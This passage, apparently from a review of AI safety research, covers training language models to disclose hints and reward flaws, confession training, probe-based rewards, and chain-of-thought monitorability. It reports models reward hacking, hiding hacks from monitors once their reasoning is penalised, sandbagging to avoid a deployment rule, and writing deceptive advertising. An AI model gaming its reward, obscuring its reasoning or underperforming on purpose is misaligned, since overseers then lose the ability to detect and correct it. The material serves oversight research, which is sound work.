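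Disclosure carried over to six kinds of hint that the model had not seen in training. Rewriting led to a g-mean (the square root of g-mean²) of 81% on these hints, while reinforcement learning with the same reward but no rewriting levelled off at about 67%. Disclosure also carried over to new subjects. After training on general exam questions, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical questions.

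Training helped much less with hints against an answer than with hints in favour of one. When a comment marked an option as incorrect, for example, training raised Qwen3-235B's g-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts suggest that the model may handle negation poorly.

They also trained models on more varied changes to the question, such as swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a different mixture of substances. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Skill with hints did not transfer to these changes, or vice versa. Another experiment suggests that this was because the models could not tell what they would be asked about. When the hint appeared only in the second question, the model had to guess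 in advance which hint to discuss, and it often guessed wrong.

The weight of five in the last step needs care because a larger weight can also teach the model to follow hints more often. Only a model that follows a hint can correct the simulator by admitting that it did.

### Teaching the habit before reinforcement learning

A developer may not know which flaw a model will exploit during reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a method called verbalisation fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to try to teach a model to disclose what influenced its answers. They found questions on which a hint had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but its reasoning did not mention the hint. Claude 4 Sonnet then edited the reasoning Llama had given without the hint, so that it said the hint had changed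 the conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these edited texts, which covered only two kinds of hint.

Next came GRPO with a deliberately flawed reward, which paid for the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The hints included five kinds that the fine-tuning had not covered. The main measure is the share of all answers that follow the hint without admitting it:

undetected = (1 − share of influenced answers that admit the hint) × share of answers influenced.

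| Training before GRPO | Admit the hint, before GRPO | Admit the hint, after GRPO | Undetected, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the hint almost every time, so the figures in the last column could fall only if the models disclosed the hint's influence. Before GRPO, training the model to ignore hints had worked best, with 2.5% undetected compared with 6% for verbalisation fine-tuning, but GRPO with the flawed reward undid that training.

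Admissions rose from 43% to 94% even though GRPO did not reward them. Turpin and colleagues suggest that this happened because a model that already discusses hints can most easily learn to exploit them by discussing them. When the researchers left three kinds of hint out of GRPO, the model still admitted 74% of their influence, and 15% of its answers were undetected hacks, compared with 63% without the fine-tuning. All of these hints resembled one another, however, so the results provide little evidence about more unusual exploits.

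Before GRPO, the model avoided false confessions in 97% of cases where a new kind of hint had not changed its answer. Late in GRPO, it named the hint almost every time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influenced and uninfluenced answers, fell from a peak of 77% to 57% (guessing would give 50%). It had mostly learned to mention hints, and because nearly every answer did follow the hint, it was not penalized for always confessing. It would be penalized if the reward were only occasionally flawed.

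The admissions also became less informative. Early on, the model often said which answer it would otherwise have favoured, but later it tended to say only "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." On questions with no hint, it sometimes claimed to be biased towards one of the first options. The researchers could not tell whether this was a false confession or a true report of a bias that nobody had planted.

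Hase and Potts compared the two methods without the later GRPO stage. On the kinds of hints used in training, their method raised the g-mean by 27 points, while verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5.

### Paying most for open influence

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of influences: extra evidence, suggested answers, pressure to fail a test on purpose, and incentives to deceive. Each prompt has a target, the answer that the added text pushes towards. One call to a judging model checks whether the answer meets the target, and a separate call checks whether the reasoning commits to the target because of the added text.

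| | Reasoning credits the added text | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer meets the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer misses the target | −2 | 0 |

In this table, unlike the earlier one, an answer can meet the target without the added text having caused it. A model that would have chosen B anyway still earns 4 for falsely claiming that a hint led it to B. If p is the chance of meeting the target, naming the influence earns 4p − 2(1 − p) on average and not naming it earns −2p, so naming it earns more whenever p is above 25%.

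The reward also favours giving in to pressure. A model pushed to fail a test earns 4 if it fails openly and 0 if it openly refuses and answers correctly. The other two methods don't create this incentive. In both, a frozen copy of the model receives private instructions to explain the role of the added text, including when it rejects that text. In SFT, the trained model imitates the copy's answers. In on-policy self-distillation, the trained model writes its own reasoning and the copy supplies the target probabilities for each token.

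To measure the results, Fu and colleagues calculated how much of a monitor's success could come from flagging answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose again that a model picks B 20% of the time without a hint and 80% with one, so at least three-quarters of its hinted B answers are due to the hint. If a monitor flags 60% of the hinted B answers, it may have flagged as many as 0.60/0.75 = 80% of the answers due to the hint, or as few as (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 47%. Guan and colleagues' score for such tests relies on the higher figure.

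The table below uses the lower one, multiplied by the share of non-target answers that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over three monitors and twelve tasks.

| Model | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.0 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.6 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 37.5 | 45.9 | 53.1 | 41.9 |

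The score rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. The methods received different amounts of training and tuning, so the table cannot show which is best. The test tasks were new to the models but used the same broad kinds of influence as the training data.

In one task, the model had to market an app that secretly collects data, and the prompt warned that downloads would suffer if it did not advertise privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive, then advertised privacy anyway. After each kind of training, the advertisement was still deceptive, but the reasoning linked the decision to the pressure for downloads, and all three monitors detected it every time. Fu and colleagues say that higher scores do not establish greater faithfulness, and they did not test models instructed to hide their reasons.

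### When the reward itself is the influence

All of these methods need a known influence to add or remove. In a real training run, the important influence may be a flaw in the reward, which never appears in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied this case with three tasks, each of which had a true and a flawed reward:

| Task | Instruction | True reward pays for | Flawed reward pays for |
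|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Staying within it | Exceeding it |
| Judging | Score two answers fairly | Equal scores | About 0.9 for Gemini's answer, 0.1 for Claude's |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing all ten | Passing some but not all |

In the judging task, people had liked both answers equally. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Nano on every task with each reward, using three random seeds. The prompts were identical, so any difference between two versions of the same model came from the reward, not from a hint that a monitor could spot.

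The models with the flawed rewards hacked them in 87% of answers on average, compared with 5% for the models with the true rewards. A few coding answers from the models with the true rewards happened to pass only some tests. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks.

The models mostly kept reasoning about the instruction while their answers violated it. In the length task, they planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. The coding results varied between runs. Some models drafted their faulty solution in the reasoning, where the monitor could check it, while others wrote little more than "Output code".

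A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence, such as a draft solution or a suspiciously long list of topics. The problem also did not depend on an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, two of the three models became even harder to monitor.

These rewards are more extreme than most real flaws because they oppose the instruction on every question. Counting the words in the answers would also have caught every hack in the length task. But the experiment shows that reasoning can become uninformative even when training doesn't penalize its content.

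### Telling the model what its reward favours

The models tended to discuss whatever was in the prompt, so Yan and Hewitt put a description of the reward there. Their method does not require the developer to know the flaw:

1. During the first training run, store the model's answers to 50 separate questions every ten steps, with their rewards.
2. Show another language model the answers to the five questions with the most varied rewards, and ask for eight short descriptions of what the reward favours.
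3. Add each description to the untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train again from the start. Half of the sampled answers come from prompts with the description and half from prompts without it, but the update always treats the plain prompt as the input. The model thus learns to bring up the description by itself.

The resulting description for the biased judge was that the reward favoured Gemini's answer regardless of quality. One coding model trained this way wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution".

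The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The table gives two versions of g-mean², averaged over the three models. The first measures whether the monitor flags hacks that the flawed reward caused and does not flag other answers. The second measures whether the monitor can tell which of the two rewards the model received.

| Task | Detecting hacks, before | After | Identifying the reward, before | After |
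|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The average gains are 24 and 42 points on a 100-point scale. In coding, the two scores differ so much partly because a model sometimes announced a buggy solution and then failed every test. That did not count as a hack, so the monitor's warning is a false alarm under the first score.

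Other false alarms involved models with the true reward. In the judging task, the reward was described as favouring a tie regardless of quality. This was accurate for these pairs of answers, but the monitor treated it as a sign of misconduct. In coding, the reward only ran the tests, but one description wrongly presented it as favouring familiar-looking solutions and possibly rejecting valid ones. A model that learns such a description falsely reports a flaw in its training reward.

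The model also learns an account that another model wrote, so that account alone is weak evidence that the model can report its own motives. To test whether the reasoning could produce the behaviour, Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning to the untrained model and had it write the answer. In coding, reasoning from the new method led to hacks 28 percentage points more often than reasoning from ordinary training. In the length task, both kinds led to hacks about equally often, since a long list of topics produces a long answer whether or not the reasoning states the aim.

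Each description covers one reward, so a new environment needs another description and a second training run. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, mostly because one model exceeded the word limit less often. A developer with an accurate description might do better to fix the reward.

### Confessions with a reward of their own

In OpenAI's confessions method, a model answers and then, when asked, writes a report listing what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did so, and any doubts. The method does not require a planted influence or a description of the reward. A judging model rewards the report only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting it. OpenAI described the method as a proof of concept, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025). ML Safety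 Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used this procedure for 25% of GPT-5's training in the experiment.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that being honest in a confession is usually easier than deceiving the second judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but a model that cheated can instead admit it and point to the exact line that fools the tests. If the judge can confirm this more than half the time, admitting it earns more reward than lying.

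They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers. Yet training confessions with the same weak judge raised their accuracy to nearly 100%.

The argument is strongest for an obvious violation that the model knows about. A false claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the original answer, and a model that could predict which flaws the judge would miss might get a higher reward by not disclosing them.

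On tests unlike the training tasks, confession training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour and to say which requirement it had violated. False confessions were already uncommon before training, and training changed little when the model had behaved well. Results were worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted that it had given wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

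A monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of hints and biases from confessions than from the chain of thought, though adding confessions sometimes helped. However, confessions can also work for a model that writes no chain of thought. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may disclose only what people think to ask about. They also found that confessions fail more often when a violation came from confusion than when it was intentional. For example, a model that removed a security check without noticing would not know to report it.

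## What happens when explanations are optimised

Confessions, disclosed hints and informative reasoning all earn reward through a grader's score, and the score is only a stand-in for the truth. A model may therefore learn to score better without becoming more truthful. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Training makes high-scoring explanations more likely.
2. Some false or incomplete explanations score at least as well as true ones.
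3. The model can change its explanation without changing what produced its behaviour.
4. Training finds these misleading explanations, and not only the truthful ones that would score as well.

If all four hold, the score can rise while the explanations get no truer. Each of them can fail, though.

Training usually raises the score, but sometimes only slightly. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reward a model whenever a monitor predicted its behaviour correctly brought limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives little guidance about how the reasoning should change.

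Whether a false explanation can score well depends on what the grader can check. A monitor that reads only the text may accept an invented plan. Hase and Potts's test is harder to pass with a false explanation, because they compare the simulator's prediction with the answer the model gives when the hint is removed. Falsely claiming to have been influenced by the hint therefore lowers the reward, but only for the kinds of influence that the researchers thought to vary.

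A model can separate its explanation from its behaviour only if it doesn't need the text to produce the behaviour. Models usually need the text for long calculations, but often don't need it for a simple decision to cheat. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold for the short decisions that monitors are meant to catch, and it will hold for more of them if models keep getting better at working without text.

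The fourth premise is empirical, and the first large test supported it. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor reading a model's reasoning could catch reward hacking in coding tasks far better than one that saw only the model's actions. This worked well even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. But when the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the model learned to keep hacking without mentioning it in its reasoning. Other experiments put optimisation pressure on written reasoning and found no such loss of monitorability.

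### Predicting when reasoning becomes less transparent

A framework that researchers proposed in 2026 tries to explain these mixed results. It splits the reward into two parts:

R = R_output(answer) + R_text(reasoning)

The part of the reward based on the output shapes the computation that leads to the answer, while the part based on the reasoning text affects only the words. Before training, the developer asks whether reasoning that scores well on the text part could truthfully describe the computation that scores well on the output part.

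If it could not, the two parts conflict. Suppose the coding model earns 1 point for passing the tests, and a monitor deducts 1 point if its reasoning mentions storing the expected results. Stored results always pass, while the model's genuine repairs pass 30% of the time.

| What the model does | Average reward, tests only | Average reward, tests and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a repair and describes it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
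| Stores the results and says so | 1 | 0 |
| Stores the results and describes a repair | 1 | 1 |

When reward depends only on the tests, open and silent cheating earn the same amount. Penalising open cheating makes silent cheating the best choice without increasing the reward for an honest repair. Even if every honest repair passed the tests, it would earn only as much as silent cheating.

The two parts are independent if some text can score well and still be truthful. For example, if there is a bonus for writing in capital letters, a model can collect all of it by truthfully writing in capitals that it will store the results.

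The rewards for the answer and the reasoning are aligned if writing reasoning that scores well requires computation that also improves the answer. Suppose a model earns 1 point for the correct sum of 15 numbers and a little more for each correct running total in its reasoning. It has to work out the totals to write them, and the last total is the answer.

The researchers trained models on several pairs of rewards in two tasks, one about code with a hidden backdoor and one about tracking a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or aligned, as the framework had predicted. The framework also predicts that aligned rewards improve monitorability, which the experiments did not show, although reasoning that starts out transparent has little room to improve. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise. Models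 seem to start with a strong tendency to reason openly, and weak or brief pressure may not overcome it, which could explain why some experiments found no loss of monitorability.

The classification was tested on only two small tasks and may be harder to make in practice. In the coin task, a penalty on length counted as conflicting because it led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. A milder penalty might have left room for readable notes. The coding penalty in the table would also be harmless if the tests rejected stored results, since silent cheating would then get no reward. To classify a reward correctly, a developer has to know whether the tests have a flaw that the model can exploit, which is what developers often need the monitor to find out.

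The framework also assumes that the reasoning is transparent to begin with and that the important computation happens in it. It is less applicable to Yan and Hewitt's models, whose reasoning became uninformative under flawed output rewards alone.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google produced the conflicting case by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

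During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working.

If the signs of hacking roughly track the number of hacks, there were about 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only 10%, from 888 to about 801. The use of hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, so the model probably still mentioned many hacks but used fewer of those terms.

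Google also did a comparable run in which the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a full-scale run.

### Why rewarding informativeness is different

The mutual-information reward also acts on the reasoning text, but it creates the opposite incentive. A model that describes a repair before every patch, whether the patch is honest or not, avoids a penalty like Google's for all its cheats, but its reasoning earns almost no reward for informativeness.

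Anwar and colleagues prove a bound that shows what is at stake for a monitor:

δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

Here δ is the most that seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt can add to the accuracy of the best possible monitor, and I(Y; Z | X) is how much information the reasoning adds about the monitored property. If I(Y; Z | X) is 0.005 nats, δ is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. A penalty on mentioning cheats directly lowers I(Y; Z | X). A reward for informativeness tends to raise it, but may only add information about other features of the output.

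Under the framework, a chain of thought that describes the cheat can score well on informativeness and also pass the tests, so the two rewards don't conflict. But neither reward depends on the explanation being true, so the mutual-information reward still needs its safeguard against private codes.

### Rewards read from inside the network

If a model can make its text look better than the computation behind it, a developer might prefer to reward something closer to that computation, such as the output of a probe like those that read the Sokoban agent's plans from its activations. This could make superficial compliance harder, because the activations may still contain signs of dishonesty when an answer only looks honest. A probe also takes little compute and works for open-ended tasks that have no automatic check.

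However, the same argument applies when a probe is the grader. The model can change the activations that the probe reads while keeping the behaviour. The developer may then lose both a reward signal and a way to inspect the model.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found both outcomes, depending on whether the probe changed during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives each token a score z, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property, and trains the model to reduce

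loss = average of max(0, 1 + z).

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum before averaging, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. A further penalty limits drift from the original model.

Training with a fixed probe failed in two models that complied with harmful requests. The loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of their answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability changed little. They also trained Qwen3-14B for honesty and tested whether it contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single refitted probe and to 0.75 with a group of them.

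They then fitted new probes to the trained models. These ranked a harmful example above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, and a dishonest one above an honest one 98% to 99% of the time, about as often as in the original models. New probes could still detect harmfulness even after training against the fixed probe had stopped that probe from working.

This is encouraging, with two reservations. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the property, and a developer has none for a motive that nobody suspects. The probe also specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should do instead. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one trained model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests, and many responses were garbled text. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

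*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that toxicity remained detectable after DPO when a probe's score chose the preferred answer in each pair, but not after supervised fine-tuning with the score in the loss, unless the researchers could retrain the probe. A plausible reason is that putting the score in the loss lets training alter the activations directly, while DPO rewards only changes in what the model writes. The paper does not settle the cause. It also notes that toxicity is easy to see in the output anyway, so deception or reward hacking would be a harder test.

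*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to block that direct route while training Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward came from probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model in training could affect its reward only by writing something different. Ratings for legibility and staying on topic multiplied the probe's score, so nonsense that scored well on the probe would earn little.

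The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Changes to the model's ordinary first drafts accounted for only 10 of those 58 points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which led it to hallucinate less in the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the reduction did not come from saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large model with web search.

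With a frozen reader, the remaining danger is text that misleads the reader, much as text can mislead any reward model. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in their setting, but accept that more optimisation could change this.

A probe can also help train the explanation itself. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a probe to estimate from the activations whether a hint influenced the answer, then trains the written reasoning to match that estimate. Because the reasoning might come to match the probe and not the actual influence, the paper also reports a measure that was not used in training. Every method of this kind needs such a check, because a score used as a reward is poor evidence that the training worked.

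In February 2026, critics attacked Goodfire for working on this at all. Nanda (2026) replied in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* that such work is a normal part of safety research and that researchers have to do it to learn whether it helps. He doesn't know whether using it on leading models would be good on balance, but he sees little immediate risk because it would be awkward to fit into current training systems.

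### Two policies for written reasoning

One policy is to reward only the output. Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes a strict version from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who says developers should never train on the method behind an output or on the technique they use to inspect it. A model trained on either learns to defeat the inspection where it matters most.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* contains the best positive argument for this policy. Reinforcement learning normally shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes the network's activations, only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The reasoning can therefore include things that would earn a penalty in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good would remove that advantage. The results of Baker and colleagues, the experiments with conflicting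 rewards and Google's two runs all support this warning.

The policy is hard to follow, however. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. Both Anthropic and Google have now accidentally done what the policy forbids.

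In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak warned that developers who keep to the policy may still shape the reasoning indirectly, and that nobody knows how much this harms monitoring at scale. Developers also have ordinary reasons to optimise the text, such as reducing cost. For example, when Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason more briefly, it became harder to monitor, even though the reward did not involve a monitor.

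The other policy is to train for monitorability on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that a model learns to write a chain of thought because it helps produce a rewarded answer. Nothing in that process preserves the details that only a monitor needs, so good monitoring is partly luck unless training aims at it. Their evidence is the separate training stage, which helped undamaged models as well as damaged ones. It repaired the damage from brevity training and from pressure by a monitor, as well as habits that a model had picked up from synthetic documents.

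The two policies overlap despite the dispute. Anwar and colleagues also keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward, and they propose adding their stage to current protections for the reasoning. A developer could leave the reasoning unrewarded throughout task training and then apply the extra stage.

A model that has learned to write informative reasoning may also have learned to control what its readers see. Anwar and colleagues say their method must avoid this, but that no training objective can guarantee it will. They tested whether training had made the model better at controlling its reasoning on request, and found no meaningful increase after adjusting for length. The test covered one set of science questions, and it measured how well the model follows instructions about its reasoning, not whether it would hide something unprompted.
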